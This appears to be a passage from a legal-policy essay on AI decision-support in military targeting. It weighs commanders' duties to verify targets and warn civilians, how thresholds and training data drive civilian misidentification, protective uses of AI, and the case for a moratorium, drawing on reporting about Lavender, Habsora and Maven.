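Whether the reliance was reasonable depends on what the commander asked. Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, says a decision-maker should ask of any piece of intelligence how accurate it is, what that judgement is based on, what else could explain it, and what other intelligence could support or disprove it. The third question matters for an estimate based on silent phones, because phones also go silent when the power fails. The 1987 commentary requires planners to call for more information even if there is "only slight doubt" about a target. That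 passage concerns the target's identity, but the same caution makes sense for a building's residents. A commander who had an hour and an idle drone, but accepted the estimate of zero without checking the building, would struggle to defend that as reasonable.

Later review is also less likely to catch a mistaken estimate of civilian presence than a mistaken identification. In the sequence the IDF describes, planners consider precautions and proportionality after the target is approved. Schmitt likewise understands that neither the Gospel nor Lavender estimates civilian harm, and that staff assess it separately. So the analyst and the senior officer who checked the man on the third floor may never have considered who lives on the other floors. If the estimate for the block is wrong, only the planners and the commander are left to catch it. The IDF requires them to use all reasonably available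 information on expected civilian harm, which is a real safeguard. However, its account mentions precautions but not warnings, and does not explain who would review a decision not to warn.

### Can reliance be reasonable without an error rate?

Critics doubt that a commander can reasonably rely on a system without knowing how often it is wrong. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI), a human rights group, has demanded that the IDF explain its use of Habsora. ACRI considers intelligence decision-makers' ability to understand and justify the system's output crucial for compliance with the laws of war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ACRI demands IDF explain use of AI targeting system*. Klaudia Klonowska argues in Articles of War's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) that engineers make a technical choice that is legally crucial when they decide whether 90 percent accuracy in testing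 is good enough for use in targeting.

Even a commander who knows the 90 percent figure may not know enough. Suppose a system correctly classifies 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of civilians. If it screens 10,000 men, of whom 500 are fighters, it marks 450 fighters and 950 civilians, so 68 percent of its proposed targets are civilians. If analysts first narrow the pool to 10,000 suspects, half of them fighters, it marks 4,500 fighters and 500 civilians, and that share falls to 10 percent. The system is equally accurate in both cases, but a commander would have much better grounds for trusting the second list.

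Defenders of the traditional view can reply that commanders have never had error rates for informers or for their own analysts, and that the law does not require them. Corn told CNN that AI is only as good as its data, and that the same is true of people. Their better reply is that nobody is supposed to rely on the tool alone. According to the IDF, analysts can see the information behind a Habsora suggestion and must test it for themselves. Mimran writes in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War* that a commander evaluating a possible target starts from the sensor data, the times of the images and the intercepted communications, then adds professional judgement. If analysts do check each suggestion against the underlying information, a high error rate mostly wastes their time, because they discard the bad suggestions.

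The comparison with informers helps the defenders less than it seems to, because an intelligence officer learns over the years which sources exaggerate, while a force with a new model has no such experience. The commentary that allows commanders to rely on others also requires "a serious check" of the information's accuracy. If software output is ordinary intelligence, that requirement applies to it too. The commander need not study the test results personally, but someone on the staff must know the results and which population they came from, and pass on what they mean for the target in question. This strengthens the traditional view but makes the duty more onerous than most official statements suggest.

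### When approval adds no check

A force can follow every formal step without checking any target. Klonowska cites the worry that people with too little time become "cogs in a mechanized process". According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF does not appear to deny that it uses technology to produce targets on a large scale. The worry about time has outlasted the debate over Gaza. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move too fast for humans to authenticate the targets (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

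A large number of targets does not by itself prove that they are checked in name only. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who preceded Cooper, said that his command had built a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. At a thousand a day, a single decision-maker would have 86 seconds for each target, but fifty teams working in parallel around the clock would have 72 minutes. Sylvia notes that having several people cross-check each target would use up some of the time that the software saves.

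Schmitt finds reports of unthinking acceptance of AI output "especially troubling", but treats it as misuse of the tools and a failing that long predates AI. He also sees the opposite danger, since officers often trust their own instincts over a machine and may ignore a correct warning from it. Mimran and Dahan concede that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting. They want another authority in the chain of command to give separate approval, without exceptions, and they want operators to have explanations they can use to question a suggestion.

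An extra approval helps only if the second person looks at something the first did not. Two forces can have the same organisation chart, with three reviewers for each target, and still let through different numbers of wrong targets. If each reviewer misses one wrong target in five, and their mistakes are independent, eight of every thousand wrong targets get past all three. If the second and third only confirm that the first has signed, two hundred do.

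The US manual gives practices that counter cognitive bias as an example of precautions beyond what the law requires. Boothby disagrees. He thinks the duty to take feasible precautions includes training or red-teaming (having colleagues argue against a conclusion) if a force knows that bias leads to misidentified targets and that these measures reduce it. His reading follows naturally from the word "feasible". The traditional view needs this reading, because otherwise a commander could comply with the law while ignoring a known reason why the staff's approvals might be worthless.

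### The facts on which the view depends

Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses either system. He relies on media reports, explanations of how the systems are used, his own experience of targeting and talks with specialists. He therefore defends a procedure without establishing whether soldiers followed it.

This view depends heavily on what the tools do. If Lavender only retrieves and sorts records, as the IDF maintains, an analyst can check its output against the originals. If it scores people on how likely they are to be militants, as the press reported, the score is a new inference, and the records may not show why it is high. The view also assumes that reviewers have the time and authority to reject suggestions and sometimes do, that later stages use new information, and that someone tells the commander about the tool's errors and the age of its data.

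For warnings, it also matters whether the staff and the display made clear that a zero was an estimate for the whole district, because a commander might otherwise reasonably mistake it for a count of the people inside.

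## Second view: the duty to verify reaches the software's data, design and thresholds

A commander can reasonably rely on software only if someone on the staff knows how often it is wrong. By the time a name reaches the commander, other people have made most of the choices that determine the error rate: which records the system learns from, which habits count as signs of a fighter, and what score puts someone on the list. On a second view of the law, the duty to verify also covers those choices. The commander must still check each proposed target, and the force must also have taken care over the system that proposed it.

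Wolf makes the fullest case for this view. He observes that most legal writing on decision-support systems focuses on the operator's time, knowledge and biases, and he looks for precautions that do not depend on the operator.

### Why the duty would reach that far back

Verification is meant to make an attacker less likely to mistake a civilian for a target. A force can raise or lower that likelihood at several points, so Wolf argues that it must do everything feasible at each of them. He imagines a force that studies a factory carefully and correctly concludes that it is a military objective, but then orders its pilots to attack from so high that they cannot tell it from similar civilian factories. If the duty covered only the study, the force could lawfully choose an altitude that defeated the study's purpose. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for another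 building. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor said a commander's duties include setting up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence, and directing forces to use available technical means to identify targets.

Article 57, however, binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an engineer who selects training data two years before a war is not planning an attack. Wolf's argument from purpose explains why the engineer's choices matter, but not who owes the duty. Afina (2024) partly answers that question in *Combat Code Compliance*, a doctoral thesis on the law that applies while developers are building targeting AI. She argues that if planners' judgement depends on a program's output, the duty to take precautions must extend to how developers build, train and test the program. She places that duty on the state,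 which must require its developers and contractors to ensure that the data are accurate.

In *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Natali Gbele argues that commanders must assess the system's reliability as well as the target. Having a human make the final decision is not enough if an opaque or poorly validated system has filtered what that person sees. She thinks the duty could rest on either the verification clause or the clause about means and methods of attack. The choice makes little difference, since both clauses bind the same people and require only what is feasible.

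For this duty, the planner who adopts an engineer's work matters more than the engineer. An officer who approves a system for a campaign, or sets the score at which names go on the target list, is planning attacks in an ordinary sense, so the duty can apply to that officer without reading the text so broadly that it covers every programmer.

### Where mistakes enter

Wolf divides the process into stages, each with its own possible errors. The table applies his stages to the man in the apartment block.

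| Stage | Possible error | A precaution | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification: which groups are lawful targets | The force counts his civilian employer as part of the armed group | Lawyers review the definition of the group | Delay, and fewer people to attack |
| Choice of method | The force uses software that makes more mistakes than its analysts | Analysts do the work by hand | Fewer targets from the same staff |
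| Choice of features and threshold | His habits resemble those of fighters | Better features, or a higher score before anyone is listed | Computing time, and more fighters missed |
| Classification by the software | A fault gives him a score that his data do not support | Engineers find and repair the fault | Later use of the system |
| Human confirmation | The reviewer accepts a wrong proposal | The reviewer checks something the software did not use | More staff, or fewer targets |
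| Identification and location | Someone else is carrying his phone | A second source confirms who is there | The real target may escape |

Most of these stages already exist in NATO and US targeting procedures under other names. Legal qualification, for instance, roughly corresponds to target development and validation in US doctrine. Dorsey and Bo also trace precautions through the whole targeting cycle, not just the final approval. They want regulators, militaries and technologists to look beyond autonomous weapons, which have had most of the attention.

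Wolf finds no sign that armies use software for legal qualification. People decide that members of a certain armed group are lawful targets, and software is then used to find the members. But a mistake in the definition of a member affects everyone the definition covers, and a force can change it without asking a lawyer. An Israeli officer quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) recalled times when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly and the system began proposing police officers and civil defence workers as targets.

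Either analysts or software may be the better method. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software should wrongly mark more civilians as targets than analysts do. If a force has tested both and the software does better, using the software is the precaution to take.

### Features that stand in for membership

A force can classify people by the fact that makes them lawful targets or by a feature that tends to accompany that fact, which Wolf calls a proxy feature. If people are lawful targets because they carry munitions for an armed group, a camera that detects them doing so detects the legally decisive fact. A uniform is a proxy feature, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the enemy's armed forces, not because of their clothes. It works well in wars where nearly every soldier wears a uniform and hardly anyone else does.

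Armed groups that live among civilians offer no such sign, so a system has to combine many weak ones. Wolf imagines ten features, where someone who shows all ten has a 90 percent probability of being a fighter. With nine, the probability might be 80 or 75 percent, depending on which is missing, and with eight it might be 70 percent. A feature can also count against membership. If the group has almost no women, learning that a person is female might reduce the probability from 90 percent to 0.1 percent.

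Press reports describe Lavender as working in this way, although the IDF disputes that account. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the system learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, searched for those characteristics among Gaza's residents and gave higher scores to people who showed several of them. It reportedly used photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections, among other material (Fortune, 2024). A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

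In a 2024 question-and-answer document, Human Rights Watch reports that the unit's head of data science gave a presentation in 2023 on a tool that used "positive unlabeled learning" to find new suspects. The training data for this method contain some people whom the army has labelled as members and many whom nobody has labelled. The algorithm identifies what the labelled people have in common and searches for it in everyone else. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was Lavender or shared its technology, and says the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". This criticism is too sweeping, because a force can check the method's results against other evidence. But the training data contain no confirmed civilians, so nobody can use them alone to measure how often the system marks civilians by mistake.

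The labels can also be wrong. One of +972 Magazine's sources worked with the team that trained Lavender and said the training data for "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. If so, the system learned to treat rescue workers' communication patterns as signs of a fighter. Afina describes a similar problem with buildings. In May 2021 Israel destroyed a Gaza tower that housed the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, and said that Hamas military intelligence operated there. Journalists who had worked in the tower for years said they had seen no sign of it. A system trained on Israel's account would treat a disputed claim as fact.

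Even a good proxy can become unreliable in war. People who flee their homes change address, and many lose their phones or lend them to relatives. Two of the book's examples would then describe much of the civilian population. A force that measured its features in peacetime would have to measure them again after the first evacuation order, which would take busy staff away from other work.

According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the IDF replied to the press that its tools output only correlations in the data. But a proxy feature is also a correlation, so the press and IDF accounts differ mainly over what officers did with the output. The quality of the correlations matters on either account.

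### Where to set the threshold

Someone must set the minimum score for inclusion on a target list. In a 2023 lecture obtained by +972 Magazine, a Unit 8200 officer said that his team ranked the results and set the threshold. One of the magazine's sources said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold.

Wolf explains the dilemma with a system in which 99 percent of the people who show every feature are fighters, but only half of all fighters do. If the force lists only full matches, it misses half of the fighters. If it accepts partial matches, it finds more fighters but also wrongly lists more civilians.

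The size of the civilian population makes this worse. In an invented example, 2 percent of a population of 1,000,000 adults are fighters. At a middle threshold, the system flags 80 percent of the 20,000 fighters and 1 percent of the 980,000 civilians. Its list therefore contains 16,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, a false discovery rate of 38 percent, even though the system classifies 99 percent of civilians correctly. The table adds invented figures for a higher and a lower threshold.

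| Threshold | Share of fighters flagged | Share of civilians flagged | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 12,000 | 1,960 | 14% |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 16,000 | 9,800 | 38% |
| Low | 90% | 3% | 18,000 | 29,400 | 62% |

An officer who lowers the threshold when there are few targets needs to know the error rate among the added names, which is much higher than the average for the whole list. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 4,000 fighters and 7,840 civilians, so two out of three added people are civilians. Lowering it from middle to low adds 2,000 fighters and 19,600 civilians, so nine in ten are civilians.

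Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population creates presumptions that people are targets, whereas the law presumes that they are civilians. An analyst could use a score without presuming that anyone is a target, for example to decide whose file to read first. Scoring conflicts with the legal presumption when a force treats a score above the threshold as settling any doubt about whether someone is a civilian. More than a third of the names on the middle list belong to civilians, so the score leaves serious doubt about everyone on it.

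According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's proposed targets by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then authorised sweeping use of the system. If the report is accurate, the army took the precaution that Wolf puts first, which is to measure the system's errors. Wolf puts it first because without it nobody can say what another safeguard would achieve.

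The test established less than "90 percent accurate" suggests. It measured a false discovery rate of 10 percent. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error from chance alone would be about three percentage points either way, which is tolerable. But the figure applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. The test also measured affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a police clerk might have counted as a correct result.

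Wolf uses "rate of false positives" to mean the false positive rate when he compares methods of classification, but the false discovery rate when he discusses features and thresholds. In the invented population, a false positive rate of 10 percent would put 98,000 civilians on the list, while a false discovery rate of 10 percent would put about 1,800 there if 16,000 fighters were listed.

### Checks after the software has chosen

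Wolf describes two ways a reviewer can catch a civilian on the list. In the first, which he calls a human plausibility test, the reviewer looks at some of the underlying data and asks whether the proposal seems right. He doubts that anyone could retrace the whole calculation in the time a military operation allows. In the second, the reviewer checks a feature that the software has not used.

Reviewers of Lavender's proposals reportedly checked whether the person was a man, which is a check of the second kind. Suppose that half the civilians on the invented middle list are women, and that reviewers remove all of these women but no fighters. That leaves 4,900 civilians among 20,900 names, a false discovery rate of 23 percent. Every remaining civilian is a man, so repeating the check would achieve nothing. If the software had already taken sex into account, the check would remove few people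 even the first time. Whoever designs the review therefore has to know which features the system uses and find one it doesn't use.

The same applies to bias in the training data. Wolf imagines a system trained on data from a place where the fighters belong mostly to one ethnic group and the civilians to another. The system may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign that someone is a fighter, and then wrongly mark civilians as fighters in a region where everyone belongs to the first group. Reviewers can look out for this only if someone tells them where the data came from.

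A correct name can still lead a force to the wrong person. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that many of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A force could also require a face match, but Wolf notes that this would add another threshold. A stricter match would mistake fewer strangers for the target but would miss him more often.

### Current data, tests and legal review

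Afina argues that keeping data accurate is itself a precaution in attack. During the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, some Russian commanders allegedly used maps from 1969, which did not show housing built in Kharkiv in the 1970s. A targeting system trained on such maps would repeat the same mistake in its proposals. She proposes that developers remove errors before training and keep the data correct for as long as the system is in use. She acknowledges that this takes a lot of time and money, so developers may be tempted to do less of it.

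The same duty would apply to the databases from which a system draws its targets. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, treat verification as continuous, and regard the strike on the Minab school as a failure to keep known data problems from affecting an attack. They cite a former US intelligence analyst who said that an internal rule required developed targets to be reviewed every three to five years, but that records went far longer without review. The rule suggests that the institution considered regular checks practicable.

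Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only partially before use, and that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not sufficiently understand. How demanding this standard is depends on what counts as sufficient understanding. A force can measure how often an opaque system is wrong by investigating a sample of its proposals, without knowing how it reached them. But the investigators need independent evidence, because if they use the same phone records as the system, they will tend to repeat its mistakes.

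Another question is whether a state must review such software for legality before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law, but it does not define those terms. Defenders of the traditional view have argued that the Gospel is not a weapon. Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, replies that non-weapons can need review too. From the way states understand the treaty's terms, she derives four criteria, and she would require review of anything that meets them all:

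- It makes international humanitarian law harder to apply.
- It is integral to military decision-making.
- It has a significant impact on military operations.
- It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

Lavender as the press described it would probably meet all four. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* maintains that staff later corroborate the intelligence. If so, the case is less clear, because the system has less influence on who dies. A review would therefore have to cover both the software and how the force uses it, and a new one would be needed when either changes. Afina also calls for repeated reviews, because systems that continue to learn change after review. In the invented example, a review at the high threshold would be of little use in judging the low one.

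Outsiders can rarely judge the results. The IDF said in a statement carried by the NZ Herald that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". That may be true, but nobody outside the army can check it without knowing what the army measured, what threshold it used and what evidence it checked the results against.

### How much is feasible

In Wolf's view, how far these precautions must go depends on weighing the civilian harm they prevent against the military disadvantage they cause. He adds that a force may not use this balance to escape the basic duty to distinguish civilians from fighters or the rule of proportionality. He also says the balance need not follow the proportionality standard, under which civilian harm rules out an attack only if it is excessive.

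Weighing a precaution's benefits against its burdens works best when the burdens are small. If engineers can halve the errors with an extra day of computing, they must do it, and reading "feasible" as "practically possible" leads to the same answer. The two readings differ when a precaution is possible but burdensome. In the invented example, the high threshold keeps 7,840 civilians off the list but misses 4,000 fighters whom the middle threshold would find. Raising the threshold is clearly practically possible, but whether the benefit outweighs the military disadvantage depends on how many civilian lives must be saved to justify letting one fighter escape. Neither Wolf nor states' declarations on the meaning of "feasible" provide that ratio.

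*The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI is making the vaguer parts of targeting law, including precautions, more mechanical and objective. Wolf's proposal has that effect because he asks commanders to quantify errors and weigh them. This is useful because an officer who has to write down "two in three added names are civilian" will find the decision harder to defend than one who only lowers a setting. But the calculation can't settle how much civilian risk is acceptable, and a commander who treats the result as the legal answer has skipped that judgement.

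An error rate can also mislead a commander who does not work out how many civilians it represents. Wolf reasons that halving the errors does more good when two in ten proposed targets are civilians than when one in a hundred is, which holds for lists of equal length. But halving the errors would spare ten civilians on a list of 100 names at the higher rate, and 100 civilians on a list of 20,000 names at the lower rate. Software makes long lists possible, so a more accurate system can need more precautions than a less accurate one.

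A more serious difficulty is that a force helps to determine how burdensome its own precautions are. Ten more minutes on each target is a small burden at twenty targets a day and a heavy one at a thousand. Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if a fast pace becomes normal, armies may adjust their idea of feasible precautions to fit it. Human Rights Watch states the opposing principle in its 2026 document, that a party which deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. Wolf's formula does not distinguish between delay that the enemy makes dangerous and delay that is a burden only because of the attacker's schedule.

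His stages suggest a way to repair it. A commander with four minutes left may be unable to do more. The officers who chose the pace, the number of reviewers and the threshold had months, and they could have added staff or lowered the daily target far more easily than the commander can delay. If the duty applies at every stage, a force should assess feasibility when it makes each choice, and a shortage it created earlier should not excuse it later. This has limits, since a force attacked without warning may have to use what it has.

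### Whether the same reasoning covers warnings

Wolf writes only about verification, but people who set rules and defaults in advance can also decide whether civilians get a warning, before any commander has thought about the residents of the targeted building. A standing order might require every strike on a listed person to be a surprise. A planning form might fill in "no warning required" whenever the presence estimate is zero. An alert that a man has come home might go only to the officers who arrange the strike.

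The warning clause makes such defaults hard to justify. It lets attackers omit a warning only when "circumstances do not permit" one, and an officer who writes an order in January doesn't know the circumstances of a strike in March. The order can reasonably record what is usually true, such as that surprise matters more against a person than against a building, but that generalization can't be applied automatically in every case. Someone has to review each strike, with enough time and authority to depart from the default.

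It is more debatable whether the officers who write the rules must also make warnings possible, because the clause does not say who must give them. If the calling team needs ten minutes and the standard procedure allows four, the procedure makes it impossible for any commander to comply. Wolf's argument from purpose applies here as it does to the factory, because otherwise a badly designed procedure could lawfully cancel the duty to warn. The duty of constant care supports the same conclusion for states that accept it.

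Schmitt's view that an attacker need not use every available method of warning counts against a broad duty to prepare, as does Quéguiner's point that a force need not own the most advanced reconnaissance equipment. Neither is a strong objection to a modest duty, under which those who set the defaults leave room for a decision, show what area an estimate covers and pass the case to whoever makes the warning calls. For the rocket-making machinery in the basement, a default of calling the residents unless an officer records a reason not to would barely burden the attacker, even if the estimate is zero. For the man on the third floor, the same default would often lead an officer to record a decision not to warn.

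## Third and fourth views: use software to protect civilians, or stop it recommending targets

Much of the technology that finds targets can also find civilians. The third view is that a force with such technology must use it to protect civilians, because more precautions become feasible as a force's capabilities grow. An army that can notice that a building has changed, spot people near a target or send an alert to one district therefore owes civilians those precautions. The fourth view is that armies should stop using AI to recommend targets until states have agreed on rules for it.

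### Where software could prevent harm

The fullest case for protective uses comes from CNA, an American research organisation that advised US and allied forces in Afghanistan. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) argue that the debate about military AI has focused mostly on keeping it from being indiscriminate and has neglected the duty to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians.

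CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* draws on about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. It distinguishes twelve pathways to harm and finds at least one of them in every incident. In Afghanistan, forces had mistaken the civilians for the target about half the time, but the US military assumed that the civilians had been close to a genuine target. Measures based on this assumption did not stop incidents from increasing between 2006 and 2008. Later steps, including a new directive on air strikes and new guidance for checkpoints, reduced civilian harm by 20 percent within a year.

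Even when the target was genuine, most of the harm came from something the force had not anticipated. For example, it had overlooked people inside a building, or people had walked into the area after the last check. Such civilians are also unlikely to get a warning, because the force doesn't know they are there. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four uses of AI as starting points, and the table applies them to the apartment block.

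| What goes wrong | What software could flag | In the apartment block |
|---|---|---|
| People arrive while the crew is watching the target | Additional people in the area | Children on the stairs at five to nine |
| The estimate of civilian harm is out of date | Differences between old and new images | Cars outside a block that planners believe is empty |
| The force follows the wrong vehicle | A swap between two vehicles | The drone loses the man's car and follows a neighbour's |
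| The crew misses a protective emblem | A red cross or red crescent | A clinic on the ground floor |

The claim that AI would have spotted the Minab school assumes a check like the one in the second row. None of these alerts settles whether an attack is lawful, because a clinic can lose its protection and an enemy can paint a red crescent on an arms depot. But the alert gives the crew a reason to look again.

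At least one such tool exists, an Australian system called Athena AI, which Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues describe in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2022). It looks for noncombatants, protective symbols and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator that a person or object must not be attacked. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote a 70-page framework for the system, which the team reviews every six months. The developer and its partners wrote the article, and it contains no results on how often the system is right.

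### What a protective tool's mistakes cost

A tool that can only interrupt an attack does less damage when it is wrong than one that proposes targets. In an invented example, a force plans 1,000 strikes, and in 50 of them civilians have entered the danger area since the last check. A detector detects the civilians in 80 percent of those cases and gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the other 950. It interrupts 135 strikes, 40 rightly and 95 wrongly. About seven in ten alerts are wrong, which would be indefensible for a list of people to kill. Here, each wrong alert leads to a second look and perhaps sometimes lets a target escape.

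The more serious danger is that the crew takes the absence of an alert as proof that nobody is there. If human observers alone noticed the civilians in 60 percent of the 50 cases, they would miss them in 20. Adding the detector would reduce the misses to 4, provided that its mistakes are independent of theirs. If the observers stopped looking because they had a detector, the force would miss 10. If the detector were new to the area and found civilians in only 30 percent of cases, relying on it alone would mean missing 35, which is worse than having no detector.

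A figure that low is realistic for early systems. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which reports that the first models in Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. So a force that adopts a protective tool has to test it where it will be used and keep its observers watching.

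### Why capability raises the standard

The legal argument needs no new rule, because what is feasible already depends partly on a force's equipment. If an analyst needs an hour to compare old and new images of each target, a commander with two hundred targets may reasonably skip some. Once software does the comparison in a minute, the same commander needs a much better reason to skip any. An omission that was lawful before the software arrived may then be a violation. Schmitt's suggestion that a force could breach its duties by failing to use tools like Lavender follows the same reasoning, although he had in mind tools that help identify targets.

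The argument extends only partly to warnings. One accepted reason for not warning civilians is that the force cannot reach them, and a new way to reach them removes that reason. The residents above the rocket-making machinery would then gain a right to a warning that the force could not previously have given. The neighbours of the man on the third floor might still get none, because being able to reach them does not remove the need for surprise.

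### Israel's alerts for its own population

Israel's missile alerts show how precise a warning can be. The country had 25 alert zones during its 2006 war with Hezbollah and now has 1,700, a source in the military's Home Front Command told AFP (*Israel using AI to fine-tune air raid alert system*, Courthouse News, 2026). With today's population of ten million, the average zone would have held 400,000 people under the old system and now holds about 5,900. AI helps predict where each projectile will land, using data from the more than 60,000 missiles, rockets, drones and other aerial threats launched at Israel since October 2023.

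An app on more than 4 million phones sends people alerts for their location, the time they need to reach a shelter and an all-clear. In June 2025 civil defence added cell broadcast, which sends a message to every switched-on phone within range of an antenna. The command also uses sirens, the media, a website and a radio frequency that stays silent except in emergencies, for observant Jews who switch off their phones on the Sabbath.

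These features address weaknesses that have made warnings in war ineffective. Staff at the Belgrade television building went back inside because they believed the threat had passed, and they had no all-clear signal. Smaller zones also reduce alarms for people not in danger. A mother in Tel Aviv told AFP that she no longer has to wake her children for every siren. She called the improvements "life-saving", though AFP gave no figures on deaths avoided.

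An attacker that wanted to warn an enemy's civilians this precisely would have one advantage over the Home Front Command: it would know where and when its own bomb will fall. Most other things would be harder. The warning might let the target escape, a risk that a government doesn't take when it warns its own people. The attacker would also need access to the enemy's phone network, which its own strikes may have damaged, and it would have to persuade people who have good reason to distrust its messages.

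The instruction would also have to change. Israelis take shelter because nobody knows exactly where a missile will land, and a direct hit on any one household is unlikely. The residents of a block that an air force is about to destroy need to leave it, because sheltering in the basement could kill them.

The alerts show that a government can warn a few thousand people without alarming a whole city. Whether an attacker could have done the same in a particular strike depends on its access to the network, the network's condition and the time available. In the case of the machinery in the basement, an attacker with that access could send every phone in range a message naming the building, without knowing who owned the phones.

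### Must a state acquire such tools?

It is much harder to show that a state must buy or build protective software. Quéguiner finds no duty to own advanced reconnaissance equipment, and the wording of Article 57 supports him, since planners can choose only among the means they have. It is also difficult to argue that states already accept a duty to buy under customary law, which depends on what states do. Lewis and Ilachinski do not see militaries anywhere seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Armies acquired even precision-guided munitions to hit targets more effectively, and these weapons do not protect civilians whom a force has mistaken for fighters.

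On the opposite reading, however, the law considers only the equipment at hand, so a state could limit its duties by never acquiring equipment that would show it the civilians. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites the US Air Force Inspector General's conclusion that a lack of high-resolution video played a role in the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. Lewis and Ilachinski also examined the strike and found that several of the tools they propose might have helped to avert it. If only the equipment at hand matters, a shortage of good video counts in the attacker's favour.

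A narrower duty avoids most of this problem without obliging poor states to buy expensive systems. A force that already has the cameras, the recognition software and the trained staff can look for civilians, even if it has only set the software to look for fighters. Keeping that setting is a decision about how to use equipment, which the duty to take feasible precautions covers. The duty also covers decisions about which units get a tool. If a tool stays at headquarters while a field unit goes without, the unit may have an excuse, but the officers who allocate the tool have to justify withholding it. A state with none of this equipment can still issue better orders, as international forces did in Afghanistan.

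### The case for a halt

Software that detects people can also lead to their deaths. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's AI detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that the US military's human observers had missed during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

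A protective system of the kind CNA proposes would have flagged the same vehicle as a sign that civilians might have entered the area. The outcome depended on how the force used the detection, and supporters of a halt doubt that armies under pressure will use such detections to hold fire.

In March 2026, Article 36, an advocacy group named after the Protocol's clause on reviewing new weapons, called on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules exist (Guyot and Moyes 2026, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*). Guyot and Moyes want those rules to prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and to let people refuse to have their personal data fed into such systems. The rules should also require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results. Guyot and Moyes object to biased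 data, mass surveillance and labelling people as candidates for violence. They also argue that the law of war assumes a morally engaged person is making the decision.

In June 2026 Human Rights Watch called on states to stop at once using AI of any kind, generative models included, as "the basis for targeting decisions". It would lift this moratorium once states had met several conditions:

- Targeting systems do not use unreliable data or data that someone gathered in breach of human rights.
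- People keep meaningful control, at a speed and scale that they can cope with mentally.
- No life-and-death decision is automated in practice.
- Systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and states are open about their use.

Its reasons are that armies field systems faster than they can test them, attack too quickly to take real precautions, and weaken the human judgement that compliance depends on. Project ASGARD, a prototype the British army tried out in Estonia in 2025, was meant to shorten targeting from hours or days to minutes. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that Israel used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Human Rights Watch adds that withdrawing a faulty system later is not a sufficient safeguard, because by then the army has tested it on real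 people.

The strongest reason for a halt, rather than better practice, is that nobody outside the armed forces can check the facts on which the other views depend, such as whether a commander's reliance on software is reasonable or whether a force has measured its error rate. The military may not have the facts either. According to Airwars (2026), a British group that monitors civilian harm, a US military spokesperson said in March 2026 that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific air strikes. The group had been investigating the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in February 2024. A US official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. A military that can't tell which strikes involved AI can't learn whether AI made them safer. Nobody could confirm that it had obeyed a moratorium either, so the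 demand for records may have to come first.

Supporters of protective AI can answer that stopping the software would not prevent human mistakes, which accounted for many of the misidentifications that CNA found in Afghanistan. Guyot and Moyes reply that imagined benefits in hypothetical scenarios should not outweigh the harm seen in real wars. Their reply is fair when the benefits are only promised, but it would be weak if a tool had passed a proper trial.

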